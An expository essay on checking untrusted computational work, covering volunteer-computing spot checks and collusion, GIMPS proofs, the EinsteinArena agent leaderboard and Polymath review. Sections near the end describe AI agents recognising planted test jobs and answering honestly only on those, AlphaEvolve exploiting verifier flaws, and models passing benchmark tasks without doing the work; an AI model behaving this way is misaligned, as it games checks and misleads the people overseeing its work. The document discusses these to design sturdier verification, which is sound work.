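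Szajda and colleagues warn that ringers that seem well hidden in theory may be easy to recognise in practice, or take too much work to make. For example, if a project has only the encrypted text and is looking for any key that turns it into readable language, a ringer would have to be a wrong key that also produces readable language. Finding enough of these could take more work than giving every job to two people.

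They found a similar difficulty with optimisation problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities. A project might plant a route of length 100 and ask contributors to report any route of that length. A contributor who has already found many shorter routes will realise that the project planted this one, and can report it while withholding the better ones. If the project uses a quick approximate method to find routes to plant, contributors can run the same method to see which routes it gives. If the project uses a thorough search instead, it has done much of the work itself.

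They solve this by having the volunteers produce the ringers. The project gives a small share of the jobs to two people each, keeps the best results that both agree on and plants them in the remaining jobs. It asks for every route below a certain length, chosen to include the ringers without singling them out. They calculate that duplicating 2% of the jobs is practically certain to find at least 100 of the 10,000 best results. This delays the project, because most jobs can't start until the duplicated ones finish.

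Ringers can't be used in some calculations. Testing whether a very large number is prime, for example, can take a long chain of steps, each of which uses the result of the one before. For such calculations, Szajda and colleagues divide each job into segments and share, for example, four jobs among five computers, so that one job is always duplicated. The server shuffles the assignments after every segment. Over five segments, this takes 25% more computing and gives a 92% chance of catching a computer that cheats in every segment. The chance is only 40% if the computer cheats in just one segment, and if the cheating is missed, the false value becomes the starting point for another volunteer's work.

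### Adaptive replication

BOINC projects reduce their checking with adaptive replication. Anderson explains that the server counts how many of each computer's results in a row it has confirmed by replication. It keeps a separate count for each version of a program, because some computers are reliable on their CPU but not on their GPU. Until the count passes a threshold, the server duplicates all of the computer's jobs for that version. After that it duplicates only some, chosen at random, and the probability of duplication falls towards zero as the count rises.

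The threshold for treating a computer as reliable can be low. On World Community Grid, a computer needed five valid results in a row, according to a volunteer relaying the chief architect's explanation in *Trusted Computer* (2012).

An earlier BOINC rule, which a volunteer quoted in GPUGRID's *Scheduling configurations updated* (2009), used an estimate of each computer's error rate. The estimate started at 10%. Each correct result multiplied it by 0.95, and each wrong one added ten percentage points. A new computer therefore needed 45 correct results to bring its estimate down to 1%. One wrong result would then raise it to 11%, and the computer would need another 47 correct results to return to 1%.

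MilkyWay@home, which models the structure of our galaxy, also took account of how much each result mattered. At first it checked only results that improved on the best solutions so far. This left most of the work unexamined because, according to the project, probably fewer than 5% of results were improvements once a search had settled down. In *adaptive validation*, the project's developer, Travis (2010), announced that the server would always check improvements and would check other results at a rate that depended on the computer's record. Even a computer with a perfect record would have 10% of its other results checked.

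Not every project thought the saving was worth the risk. According to a reply in Einstein@Home's *Quorum of one*, the scientists behind the project's search for gravitational waves discussed adaptive replication at least twice and voted strongly against it each time. One possible reason is that a computer's good record gives little warning of errors that don't recur. *The Einstein@Home search for periodic gravitational waves in LIGO S4 data* (2008) reports that 0.36% of the results that computers returned as successful were invalid, and that the errors were typically unique and could not be reproduced.

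### Earning trust and then cheating

A contributor can work honestly until the project trusts the account and then start faking results. Suppose the server checks every job until it has confirmed ten in a row, then checks each job with probability 1/*N*, where *N* is the current count. Only a checked job can raise the count, so raising it by one takes about *N* jobs. The contributor must complete about 4,900 jobs honestly to reach a count of 100. The server then checks one job in 100, so on average 99 false results will pass before it catches one.

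Those 99 results are about 2% of everything the contributor has sent. An attacker who waits for a count of 1,000 can expect to pass 999 false results. But the attacker must first do about half a million jobs, so the share drops to 0.2%. This supports Anderson's statement that adaptive replication can keep the error rate low even when some volunteers are malicious.

But a low average may not be enough. An attacker who wants to hide one particular discovery, or to ruin a calculation that a single error would spoil, may be willing to do thousands of honest jobs first. People have attacked open-source software in a similar way, by first becoming trusted maintainers.

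The project can limit the damage by setting a minimum check rate. If it always checks at least 5% of jobs, an average of at most 19 false results pass before it catches one. It can reduce the damage further by then discarding the contributor's earlier unchecked results, as Sarmenta recommended. The attacker's best plan is then to fake a limited number of jobs and leave before failing a check. The last column of the table shows how many false results this plan leaves in the record on average.

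| Minimum check rate | False results that pass before the project catches one | False results left if the project discards a caught cheat's work |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 37 |
| 5% | 19 | 7 |
| 10% | 9 | 3.5 |
| 20% | 4 | 1.6 |

Discarding old results is practical only if nobody has built on them yet. A project that publishes everything immediately would also have to find and withdraw the later work that used the false results, so it has more reason to set a high minimum for how much work it checks.

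Sarmenta also suggested giving less credibility to results that arrive late in a batch, when a cheat is more likely to have built up a good record. Honest contributors would also lose some of the trust they had earned. MilkyWay@home's rule seems better suited to projects that can recognise an important result. A trusted account could not use its record to get a false discovery accepted, because the server checked every apparent improvement. The account could still hide a real discovery by reporting a poor result instead, and only the 10% minimum protected against that.

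### Collusion

Comparing answers fails when one person controls both copies of a job. Szajda, Lawson and Owen point out in *Toward an Optimal Redundancy Strategy for Distributed Computations* that a determined individual can obtain hundreds of user names. These would be hard to notice in a large project, since SETI@home gained more than 5,000 new names on some days. They calculate that in a project with *N* jobs, each sent to two participants, someone who controls 1/√*N* of the participants can expect to receive both copies of at least one job. With a million jobs, that share is 0.1%.

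This arrangement is weak against someone who holds two copies of a job, because they know there are no others. Golle and Stuart Stubblebine proposed varying the number of copies. The project might send out 71% of its jobs once, 21% twice, 6% three times and the rest more often still, without telling anyone which are which. This takes about 41% more computing than sending every job once, whereas sending every job twice takes 100% more. A cheat who holds one copy of a job and fakes it has a 50% chance of contradicting somebody else's answer. With two copies, the chance rises to 65%, because jobs with many copies are more likely to have reached the same person twice.

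These figures apply to a cheat who controls a very small part of the project. For one who controls 10% of all the copies, the lower figure falls from 50% to 46%. The project must also verify the few jobs with the most copies itself, since one cheat could hold every copy of such a job. Szajda and colleagues prove that any scheme of this type needs at least a third more computing than sending each job once to guarantee a 50% chance of detection.

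Finding a cheat's other accounts would be even more useful. Szajda, Owen and colleagues, in *An Alternate Multiplicity-2 Task Assignment Scheme for Distributed Computations*, do this by dividing jobs into small pieces and assigning them so that every pair of accounts shares exactly one piece. With 100 accounts, there are 4,950 pieces and each account handles 99. If one person owns ten of the accounts, they control both copies of 45 pieces.

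Suppose the person fakes all 45 pieces, and the project recomputes 99 pieces chosen at random, the same amount of work it gives one account. By their formula, the project has about a 60% chance of finding at least one fake. If it had used ordinary pairs and recomputed one complete job, the chance would have been 0.9%. Finding one fake exposes two accounts. The project can then recompute the other 98 pieces from either account and identify the remaining eight, because each shares a faked piece with it.

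A more careful cheat would not fake every shared piece and would be harder to find. The scheme also requires much more record-keeping, so large projects would have to divide their participants into groups and apply it within each group. The scheme is no use for jobs that can't be divided, such as a long simulation of a folding protein.

*Pipelined Algorithms to Detect Cheating in Long-Term Grid Computations* (2009) offers a stronger guarantee. Participants test each other in pairs, and two who agree must be either both honest or both dishonest. Pairs then test other pairs, and larger groups test each other. Five rounds are enough to identify every false reply if at most 10% of participants are dishonest. The paper describes that limit as ten times the level at SETI@home, but a project that lets anyone open accounts freely cannot enforce it.

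Sarmenta simulated a project that waited for an answer to reach the credibility threshold, then treated everyone who had given a different answer as having failed a check. It expelled them and discarded their other results. If it did this after an ordinary majority vote, a few cheats could outvote an honest contributor and get that person expelled. Waiting for the threshold makes such a mistake unlikely. In the simulation, a fifth of the contributors were cheats, their false answers always matched, and they could return after being expelled. The project reached an error rate of one in a million with about 2.5 times the computing of an unchecked project, compared with about 3.5 times when it used only ordinary spot checks.

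The simulated cheaters gave matching answers but decided separately when to cheat. Real colluders could compare their jobs first and fake results only for jobs where they held enough copies to win the vote. They would then never be outvoted, and the project could catch them only through its ordinary spot checks.

### Can an AI agent recognise a planted test?

Volunteers' computers run whatever jobs they receive, so the program can't treat a ringer differently unless somebody modifies it. An AI agent reads each job before starting it and may notice that the problem is unusually tidy or that its answer is already known. Agents that share a memory or an operator can also compare their jobs and find the ones the project has reused.

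Ringers are less effective if an agent can recognise them. Suppose 10% of an agent's jobs are ringers, and the agent recognises 80% of them and does those honestly. Only 2% of its jobs then still work as checks. The chance of catching it after 20 fakes drops from 88% to 33%, and the worst-case share of false results in Sarmenta's example rises from 0.19% to nearly 1%. The project would see no sign of this in its records, because an agent that recognises ringers will also pass more of them.

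Good ringers are also harder to make for research than for a search through keys. If the project plants a solved problem, the agent may pass by remembering the published solution or looking it up, without doing the kind of work the project meant to check. An unpublished result avoids this, but the project has to produce it first and can't use it many times.

It is safer to wait until the agent has submitted its work before choosing which jobs to check. The project then repeats a random sample of the finished jobs, so the agent can't tell from a job's contents whether it will be checked. The agent may still guess that the project will check surprising results more closely than routine ones, so the sample has to include routine results. The disadvantage is that the project doesn't know the answers in advance, so it has to redo every job it checks.

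## When can an answer be checked without repeating the work?

Some answers are much easier to confirm than to find. Discovering that 8,388,607 is not a prime number could take a long search, but once somebody reports that it equals 47 × 178,481, anyone can do the multiplication. These factors are a certificate, which is data sent with an answer so that anyone can confirm it with much less work than finding it would take. The project doesn't have to trust the sender or know whether the sender calculated, guessed or copied the factors.

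A factor of a large number can be checked without repeating the search that found it. The Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search (GIMPS), a volunteer computing project that began in 1996, looks for primes of the form 2ᴾ − 1. The numbers it now tests have tens of millions of digits, but checking a factor of one is still quick. GIMPS's *Mathematics and Research Strategy* demonstrates the method by checking that 47 divides 2²³ − 1 (8,388,607). Starting from 1, the method squares once for each of the five binary digits of 23, doubles the result if that digit is 1, and keeps only the remainder on division by 47. The final remainder, which is that of 2²³, is 1, so 47 divides 2²³ − 1. GIMPS has also found a 45-digit factor of 2¹⁷⁵⁰⁴¹⁴¹ − 1, which has more than five million digits, and the same method confirms it in 25 squarings.

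No comparable certificate shows that a volunteer looked for factors and found none. GIMPS can tolerate false reports of this kind, because a missed factor only leads to an unnecessary longer test. Nearly all the numbers that reach the longer test are composite (not prime). *Certifying Giant Nonprimes*, by Hoffmann, Hubáček and colleagues, explains that the test establishes this without finding a factor. Until recently, the only way to confirm the result was to run the test again.

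### Why GIMPS ran every test twice

Before 2018, GIMPS used the Lucas-Lehmer test. It starts with 4, then repeatedly squares the current value, subtracts 2 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 2ᴾ − 1. The number 2ᴾ − 1 is prime if and only if the remainder is zero after *P* − 2 steps. For 2⁷ − 1 = 127, the values are 4, 14, 67, 42, 111 and 0, so 127 is prime.

*An Efficient Modular Exponentiation Proof Scheme* (2022) points out that testing whether a very large number is prime can take a month, and that a single error makes everything after it wrong. A prime would then almost certainly look composite. According to GIMPS, about 1.5% of Lucas-Lehmer results were wrong even when the program had reported no serious error, and about half were wrong when it had.

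GIMPS therefore tested each number twice and required the last 64 bits of the final value, called the residue, to match. Having to report the residue also prevented a cheat from simply answering "composite". The second test took as long as the first and usually came about eight years later, because GIMPS gave these jobs to slower computers. A prime that the first test missed could go unnoticed until then.

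The program also shifted the starting value by a random number of binary places to guard against its own bugs. The two tests then processed different data, but their residues should still match once the program had undone the shift. GIMPS's *PrimeNet Exponent Status* shows four volunteers' results for the exponent 1,341,023. Two used no shift, so the same bug could have affected both, but the other two used different shifts and returned the same residue.

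### The Gerbicz check

In 2018, GIMPS switched to a test based on a theorem of Fermat. Its main calculation is again a long chain of squarings, but without the subtraction. Robert Gerbicz had found a way for a computer to check such a chain while computing it.

For example, arithmetic modulo 77 keeps only the remainder after dividing by 77. Starting with 2 and squaring repeatedly gives 2, 4, 16, 25 and 9. The computer saves every second value: 2, 16 and 9. Squaring twice turns 2 into 16 and 16 into 9, so it must also turn 2 × 16 into 16 × 9. The first product is 32, and squaring it twice gives 67. The second is 144, which also leaves 67. If a fault had changed the 9 to a 10, the second product would have left 6, and the mismatch would have shown that the computer had to go back.

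In a real test, the computer combines many saved values into one comparison. If it saves a value every 1,000 squarings and makes a comparison every million, the check adds about 2,000 multiplications to each million squarings, or 0.2%. GIMPS says the results are more than 99.999% reliable, whereas a first test used to have a 1% or 2% chance of missing a prime.

The Gerbicz check catches hardware errors but not forgery, because it runs on the volunteer's own computer. Someone who invents a residue can report that the check succeeded too. The check may also miss errors elsewhere in the program. GIMPS therefore continued to run second tests.

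### Proofs that replace the second test

The cryptographer Krzysztof Pietrzak devised a way to prove the result of a long chain of squarings to someone who hasn't repeated them. Hoffmann and colleagues credit Pavel Atnashev with demonstrating in 2020 that the method could work for these prime tests. GIMPS added proofs to its software that year and says that verifying one is over 100 times faster than repeating the test. GIMPS now requires either a certified proof or a second Lucas-Lehmer test for every first test.

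Pietrzak's protocol repeatedly replaces a claim about a long chain of squarings with a claim about a chain half as long. For example, the volunteer (the prover) might claim that squaring 2 four times modulo 77 gives 9.

1. The prover sends the midpoint, 16. This divides the claim in two: squaring 2 twice gives 16, and squaring 16 twice gives 9.
2. The verifier picks a random number *r*, in this case 3.
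3. They merge the two half-claims by raising the numbers in the first to the power *r* and multiplying them by those in the second. The new starting value is 2³ × 16, which leaves 51. The new final value is 16³ × 9, which leaves 58.
4. The remaining claim is that squaring 51 twice gives 58. This is true, because 51 squared leaves 60 and 60 squared leaves 58.

Merging true claims produces another true claim because the square of a product is the product of the squares. In the next round, the midpoint is 60. If the verifier picks 5, the claim becomes that squaring 72 once gives 25, which the verifier can confirm with one multiplication. Checking a chain of 100 million squarings takes about 27 rounds of a few hundred multiplications each.

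Suppose the prover had claimed the answer was 10 and sent the correct midpoint. The merged claim would have been that squaring 51 twice gives 73, which is false. A dishonest prover could also send a false midpoint, hoping that the two errors cancel. If the prover multiplies the true midpoint by an error *a*, the errors cancel only if *a*ʳ equals one particular number, which the prover has fixed before learning *r*.

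The order of *a* is the number of steps it takes for its powers to repeat. A suitable group, here a set of numbers to calculate with, contains no errors of small order that a cheat could use. If the order is larger than the range from which the verifier picks *r*, at most one choice of *r* will let the false claim through. With an 80-bit *r*, the chance of the false claim getting through in each round is at most about one in 10²⁴.

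The numbers modulo 77 are not a suitable group, because −1 has order 2. A cheat can claim that squaring 2 four times gives −9 instead of 9, and send −16 instead of 16 as the midpoint. If *r* is odd, the minus signs cancel and the merged claim is true. If *r* is even, the merged claim is still wrong by a factor of −1, and the cheat can try again in the next round.

The same trick threatens the real projects, because −1 also has order 2 modulo a very large prime. Hoffmann, Pietrzak and colleagues show how a volunteer could use it to falsely certify a prime as composite. They demonstrate this for Proth numbers, which have the form *k* × 2ⁿ + 1 and are tested by the PrimeGrid project. They say that the proofs used by PrimeGrid and GIMPS reliably catch accidental errors but offer no guarantee against deliberate ones, and that both projects knew this. GIMPS's statement that its proofs cannot be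 faked is therefore too strong. The trick saves a volunteer no work, since it requires the true midpoint, but it could help somebody hide a prime.

Hoffmann and colleagues repair the protocol for Proth numbers by adding checks on the order of the possible error. Repeating the test on the largest Proth prime known when they wrote would take about 31 million multiplications. With the repaired protocol, the volunteer would do about 13,000 extra multiplications and the verifier about 10,000, and the proof would occupy 102 megabytes. The proof certifies only that a number is composite, which is enough because apparent primes are so rare that a project can retest them all.

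In practice, the volunteer doesn't wait for a verifier to reply in each round. The software calculates *r* from the claim and the midpoint using a hash function, whose output nobody can predict or control. This is safe only if *r* depends on the whole claim. OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) describes six systems for proving that a program ran correctly that left part of the claim out of this calculation. An attacker could learn *r* first, then adjust that part to suit it and prove something mathematically impossible.

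### Random checks of a finished answer

A verifier can sometimes check an answer with little computation and without any extra data. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) uses Freivalds' algorithm to check the product of two large matrices, or tables of numbers. To check whether the product of *A* and *B* is *C* without multiplying *A* by *B*, the verifier picks a random list of zeros and ones. It multiplies the list by *B* and then by *A*, and compares the result with the list multiplied by *C*.

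For tables with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the ordinary way of multiplying *A* by *B* takes a billion multiplications, while each random check takes three million. A wrong answer has at most a 1 in 2 chance of passing one check and at most a 1 in 256 chance of passing eight. Eight checks require 2.4% as many multiplications as the original work. The contributor must not know the random lists in advance, or they could construct a wrong answer that passes.

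These probabilities assume exact arithmetic. Computers usually round, so even a correct product does not match exactly. The paper measures the typical rounding error on each device and accepts a discrepancy of up to three times that amount. In its test, a corrupted product was rejected because its discrepancy was more than three times the permitted limit, but a small enough corruption would have passed.

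### How EinsteinArena scores constructions

A mathematical construction can be its own certificate. In the kissing number problem, for example, the aim is to arrange as many spheres as possible around a central one of the same size, so that they all touch it and none overlap. A program can confirm that an arrangement of 604 spheres is valid by checking all 182,106 pairs, which takes a laptop very little time. A formal proof is another kind of certificate, and is checked by the kernel of a proof assistant.

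When a result can be checked directly, people can accept it from an AI agent without studying how the agent found it. *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of several agents that improved the best known arrangements in 19 dimensions. For the later paper *Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61* (2026), an agent wrote and ran the search and prepared the manuscript. The human author chose the problem and the experiments, and checked the verification code and the certificates.

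EinsteinArena, which researchers at Together AI and Stanford launched in March 2026, opens this kind of work to any agent. Each problem has a description, a required format and a verifier, which is a Python program that scores submissions. Agents can download the verifier, test their ideas locally and submit only when they expect an improvement, according to Bianchi and colleagues. The server then runs the same verifier in an isolated sandbox. Since agents submit data such as coordinates, the server doesn't have to run their code.

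To take first place, a submission must beat the current best by a minimum amount, which differs between problems. This prevents agents from gaining the lead through trivial changes or rounding differences between computers. But the site may also deny first place to a real but very small improvement.

An agent must also do a small amount of computing to register. The server sends it a random value, and the agent looks for a number that, when hashed together with that value, gives a result starting with a set number of zero bits. Each extra zero doubles the average number of attempts, but the server needs only one hash to check the answer. The work is trivial for one account but adds up for somebody opening thousands. Registration mainly limits spam. New accounts are less dangerous here than in volunteer computing, because the server fully checks every submission and gives accounts no credit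 for their past record.

The verifier can establish that a construction is valid, but not who deserves credit for it. The site lets agents' owners stay anonymous. It has no interface for people to submit work, which Bianchi and colleagues say helps the leaderboard reflect agents' abilities. But in *Human-AI Collaboration on Open Math Problems*, Kang, who worked with the agent ClaudeExplorer, writes that their breakthrough on one problem came from a human idea.

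Together AI's *EinsteinArena* (2026) listed 11 record results in April, and a May paper by Bianchi and colleagues lists 12. Only nine appear on both lists. The records vary in importance. The best packing of 26 circles in a square improved by only 0.00000001, and another system has since beaten the arena's result on the Erdős minimum overlap problem. The largest gap between the old and new scores is on a problem related to the prime number theorem, but people already had much better solutions to that problem, as the paper acknowledges.

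### From 593 spheres to 604

Mathematicians know the exact kissing number only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24. For about 40 years, the best known arrangement in 11 dimensions had 582 spheres. Mikhail Ganzhinov found one with 592 in 2022, and Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to write and improve search programs, reached 593 in 2025. HIIT's *Researcher cracks new ‘kissing number’ bounds* reports that Ganzhinov thought the bound was still weak and could go well beyond 600.

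EinsteinArena first asked agents for an arrangement of 594 spheres. Checking only whether an arrangement was valid would not show an agent whether it was getting closer, so the verifier added up how much each pair of spheres overlapped. A score of zero meant that the arrangement was valid. Early agents made small improvements to arrangements that were far from valid. On 8 April, an agent called alpha_omega_agents submitted a much better one in which the spheres overlapped only slightly.

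Other agents downloaded it and continued. One, KawaiiCorgi, replaced the score with a smoother function that was easier to minimise, and reduced the overlap to about 10⁻⁵⁰. It then noticed that the products between pairs of vectors were very close to whole numbers. It moved the coordinates to the exact values this suggested, and the overlap disappeared.

The organisers then had agents extend the arrangement. The agents reached 600 spheres fairly easily and found that all the arrangements from 594 to 600 shared 496 vectors. They reached 604 by keeping these and adding 108 vectors of a new kind. In a talk summarised in AI Engineer's *Einstein Arena* (2026), James Zou, one of the organisers, explained that this is a lower bound, so an arrangement of 605 may exist. Zou credited the agents' collaboration, but nobody has compared the arena with a single agent given the same computing power.

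### When 16 digits are not enough

The original verifier was not precise enough to check the near-valid arrangements. Double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits. If the centres of two spheres of radius 1 are 2 − 10⁻²⁰ apart, the spheres overlap, but the computer rounds the distance to 2. Rounding can also make two spheres that exactly touch appear to overlap, so the verifier could have accepted an invalid arrangement or rejected a valid one. Together AI says the organisers had to improve the verifier overnight while agents were still competing. They eventually rebuilt it to use 80 digits.

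With 80 digits, the verifier could detect an overlap of 10⁻⁵⁰ but would miss one of 10⁻⁹⁰. More digits would let it detect smaller overlaps, but the exact coordinates made it possible to rule out overlaps of any size. All the vectors in the common part of the arrangement have length 2, so two spheres don't overlap as long as the inner product of their vectors (the sum of the products of matching coordinates) is at most 2. The coordinates are whole numbers, so the calculation involves no rounding.

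The 108 added vectors contain multiples of √2, but a person can still check them by sorting the pairs into a few types. One type has an inner product of 1 + 2√2/3, or about 1.94, so there is a gap between those spheres. This check is better evidence than any score from the verifier, because it doesn't depend on how many digits a program keeps.

Automatic verifiers can accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) examines programs that mark mathematical answers when companies train language models. One accepts any answer within one part in 10,000 of the correct value. It accepted every answer that was wrong by one when the correct answer was 10,000 or more, and rejected every such answer when the correct answer was smaller. Overall, it accepted 16% of the answers that were wrong by one. Some verifiers also rejected correct expressions that ended with a full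 stop.

*Verifying formulas for interventional distributions* (2026), a paper on formulas for cause and effect, gives an example in which the difference between a right and a wrong formula halves each time the problem grows by one step. A verifier that tolerates differences of up to one in a million accepts the wrong formula from the 19th step on. Exact arithmetic avoids this error, and for one class of models the paper uses it to limit the probability of a false acceptance.

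Exact arithmetic is slower, so projects often search with rounded numbers and calculate exactly only at the end. *NeuralCert* (2026) describes such a system, whose developers treated every disagreement between the rounded and exact results as a sign of a bug. All but one of the defects they list caused such a disagreement without an error message, and only on larger problems.

Another approach is to limit the precision of submissions. In a contest to pack semicircles into a small circle, Paradigm rounds all coordinates to six decimal places before scoring. It still permits overlaps with an area below one millionth, so a winning arrangement may not be strictly valid.

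### Agents find the gaps in a verifier

Agents optimise for the verifier's score, so they will find the places where it differs from the project's goals. Suppose a bug gives one candidate in a million a falsely high score. A project that receives 100 submissions from people will probably never notice the bug. An agent that tries ten million candidates on its own computer will find about ten such candidates on average, and it will submit them because they score best, even if it doesn't intend to cheat.

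*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaEvolve, when used on 67 problems, sometimes exploited flaws in the verifier instead of solving the problem. A common flaw was checking a condition only at selected points when it had to hold everywhere, so an agent could satisfy it at those points and violate it between them.

In one EinsteinArena problem, agents look for a polynomial whose largest value on a circle is as small as possible. The verifier estimates that maximum by evaluating the polynomial at a million evenly spaced points. The true maximum may lie between two of them, but a polynomial of degree 69 cannot change much over such a short distance. A classical inequality shows that the verifier underestimates the maximum by less than one part in ten million. The agents improved the score by about 4%, so this error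 doesn't affect the record.

The check for the prime number theorem problem is less secure. The submitted function must stay at or below 1 for every number from 1 upwards, but the verifier tests only ten million random points in a limited range. A function could stay within the limit throughout that range and exceed it further out. A high score is therefore good evidence but not a certificate, which would require a proof that the condition holds beyond the tested range.

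A verifier can work correctly and still check the wrong thing. Zou reported that agents could solve 20–50% of the tasks in some data science benchmarks without looking at the data, so their correct answers didn't show that they had done the analysis. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) leaves mathematicians to design scores that reflect the mathematics they care about, which a program can't do by checking more digits, and then to prove any general statement the constructions suggest.

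### Should agents be able to see the verifier?

Bianchi and colleagues argue that verifiers must be public because agents optimise against them so aggressively. Anyone can then reproduce a score, and agents can work towards the real target instead of guessing at it. Public use also exposes bugs, as happened with the kissing number verifier. The opposing argument is that a public verifier helps agents find its weaknesses by letting them search privately, so the project sees only the successful attempt. If the verifier is hidden, every attempt goes through the server, which can record it and limit how many each agent makes.

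Hiding a verifier gives limited protection. Zhong, Segal and colleagues examined 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for AI agents and found that leading models could pass 323 of them (16%) without doing the work. The models had seen only the task description, but they could predict the hidden tests well enough to exploit them.

Bugs may also last longer in hidden verifiers. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) used hidden tests to judge whether agents had rebuilt old scientific software. The developers found 28 defects in the tests, of which 24 caused correct work to be rejected and two let incorrect work through. In an earlier version of the paper, they had claimed that passing certain exact tests showed that an agent had used a proper numerical method, but they withdrew this claim after finding a much simpler program that passed every test. They found the flaw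 by attacking their own verifier, which outsiders could not have done as easily.

How much of a verifier to publish depends on how completely it checks the claim. An exact test of every pair of spheres can be public, because the only way to pass it is to submit a valid arrangement. If the verifier tests only a sample, the method can still be public, but the project should choose the sample after the agent submits its answer, as with spot checks. Freivalds' check and Pietrzak's protocol both work this way.

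Random checks also have to allow for repeated attempts. Eight rounds of Freivalds' check accept a wrong answer with probability at most 1/256, which may be enough for a single submission. But an agent that can submit 1,000 wrong answers could have a 98% chance of getting at least one accepted. Forty rounds would reduce that chance to about one in a billion, with five times the computation.

Zhong and colleagues propose finding a verifier's weaknesses before contributors do. One AI agent tries to pass the verifier without solving the task, a second fixes each flaw the first finds, and a third confirms that honest solutions still pass. This can't show that no flaws remain, so a project also needs a way to correct its record. EinsteinArena keeps each agent's successive best submissions, so the organisers can run an improved verifier on all of them and remove any that fail.

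## How did the Polymath projects vet ideas from anyone?

The Polymath projects relied on human readers to judge arguments posted as blog comments. A program can score an arrangement of spheres, but in 2009 none could judge such an argument. The projects' rules kept each comment short.

Gowers first tried the idea on the density Hales-Jewett theorem, which concerns a many-dimensional version of noughts and crosses. Mathematicians already had a proof that used advanced methods, but Gowers wanted a more direct one. Barany (2010), in *But this is blog maths and we're free to make up conventions*, studied how participants used the blog. He reports that Gowers began with twelve ground rules and expanded them to fifteen after several days of discussion.

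### How the rules exposed errors

*Massively Collaborative Mathematics* reports that Gowers asked for short comments that each expressed a single idea. He also had participants number them. A reader who doubted a step could check it quickly and say which comment was wrong.

He welcomed incomplete ideas too. The polymath blog's *General polymath rules* later included the line "It's OK for a mathematical thought to be tentative, incomplete, or even incorrect". People could therefore post an idea before building much on it, so a mistake wasted little work. In *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (Polymath, 2014), a collection of participants' accounts of the eighth project, Gergely Harcos recalls posting several "proofs" of an inequality before finding out that it was false. James Maynard thought his half-formed ideas were probably more useful than finished versions would have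 been a few days later.

The rule that departed furthest from ordinary practice discouraged private work. Gowers asked people not to write anything that required them to go away and calculate on paper. If somebody works alone on a 20-step argument and the third step is wrong, the 17 steps after it are wasted, and a reader has to look for the error among all 20. If they post each step as they go, a reader can object at the third. Barany notes that participants treated the rule as a guiding principle and did not follow it strictly. The later rules only asked participants to tell the others before working offline for a long time.

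The projects also separated proposals from results by putting ideas in a research thread and finished arguments and other "settled knowledge" on a wiki. Newcomers could start from the wiki without working out which of several hundred comments had turned out to be wrong. But somebody still had to assemble the argument. Polymath1 had a convincing outline of its proof after six weeks, but writing it up took closer to six months.

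### One claim, from comment to paper

In May 2013, Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 70 million apart. In *Polymath proposal*, Tao (2013) suggested a project to lower that number and understand the proof.

The size of the gap depended on another number, *k*₀. A list of whole numbers is admissible if, for every prime *p*, it misses at least one possible remainder on division by *p*. For example, 0, 2, 6 is admissible, but 0, 2, 4 is not, because it covers all three remainders on division by 3. If an admissible list has *k*₀ numbers, there are infinitely many whole numbers that can be added to every entry to give a list containing at least two primes. Those primes can't be further apart than the width of the list, and a smaller *k*₀ allows a narrower list, so it gives a smaller gap. Zhang's *k*₀ was 3.5 million, and by 3 June others had reduced it to 341,640.

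That value depended on a parameter called ϖ, which Zhang had set at 1/1,168. On 4 June, someone posting as v08ltu commented that Zhang had chosen this value for convenience. After going through the inequalities in the paper, v08ltu suggested 1/240 as a tentative goal and doubted that all of Zhang's constants had to be as they were. A formula that Scott Morrison posted a few hours later implied that 1/240 would cut *k*₀ to about 14,500. Tao replied to v08ltu within an hour that the others might need a while to confirm the calculations, and directed v08ltu to a reading seminar he had just opened on Zhang's paper.

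Polymath8's wiki page, *Bounded gaps between primes*, recorded one suggested value as "1/240??". One question mark meant a value was unconfirmed or conditional, and two meant it was only the theoretical limit of an analysis. Participants struck through values they had retracted.

János Pintz had released a preprint that improved on Zhang's constants. On 7 June, Tao wrote that it had helped the project improve its own values by a factor of about seven. The same day, Zhi-Wei Sun used a *k*₀ of 11,018, if correct, to obtain a gap of 116,386. Participants then found faults in the preprint. One exponent should have been −5*a*/2 instead of 3*a*/2, an error that affected the rest of the paper's numbers, and another step relied on an unjustified estimate in an earlier article. The project retracted many of its results and on 8 June confirmed a *k*₀ of 26,024, more than twice the value Sun had used,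 and a gap of 285,752. The confirmed work, by v08ltu and Ben Green, allowed ϖ to be at most 1/828, far short of the original goal.

Sun's comment made two kinds of claim. Anyone could check that his list was admissible by running his short program, and the list remained admissible after the value of *k*₀ had failed. Checking that value required an expert to read an argument. Polymath8 later automated the checking of lists with an online database of the narrowest known ones, but it did not automate the checking of arguments.

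By the end of July, *k*₀ was down to 632, which gave the first phase's final gap of 4,680. Participants spent the next few months writing the paper, and by 21 October they had proofread every section on these results at least twice. Emmanuel Kowalski checked the whole text line by line and recalculated every constant. He found one rather minor mathematical mistake, and the journal's referees then found a few more. That is a low error rate for a 163-page draft, but even very careful public reading missed some errors.

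### A few people did most of the reading

Anyone could comment, but most of the activity came from a small group. *The polymath project* (Cranshaw and Kittur, 2011) analysed the record of Polymath1 and found that a small percentage of its 39 contributors wrote most of the content, although nearly all of them contributed something influential. Scientific American called it a disappointment that just six people, all professional mathematicians, did most of the work.

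*Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems*, by Kloumann, Tan and colleagues, compared the research projects with "mini-polymaths", in which volunteers worked the same way on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. In the research projects, a few people made a substantially larger share of the contributions. One possible reason is that far fewer people can judge a research argument than an olympiad solution.

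Polymath1 received more than 20 comments a day and over 1,000 in all. Barany attributes the filtering largely to Gowers and Tao, who commented constantly and whose assessments showed everyone else which ideas to pursue. Responses varied in the proposal thread for Polymath8, where Tao answered the commenter v08ltu in detail, but nobody replied when another participant asked whether Ramanujan primes might be relevant.

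This filter leaves no record of rejected ideas. A comment without a reply may be wrong, irrelevant or unread, so a project can't tell how many good ideas it has lost. The polymath blog tried letting readers rate each comment "Useful" or "Needs Work". Tao acknowledged that people were also using the ratings to show whether they liked a comment, and another reader pointed out that six votes meant little unless you knew how many people had read the comment.

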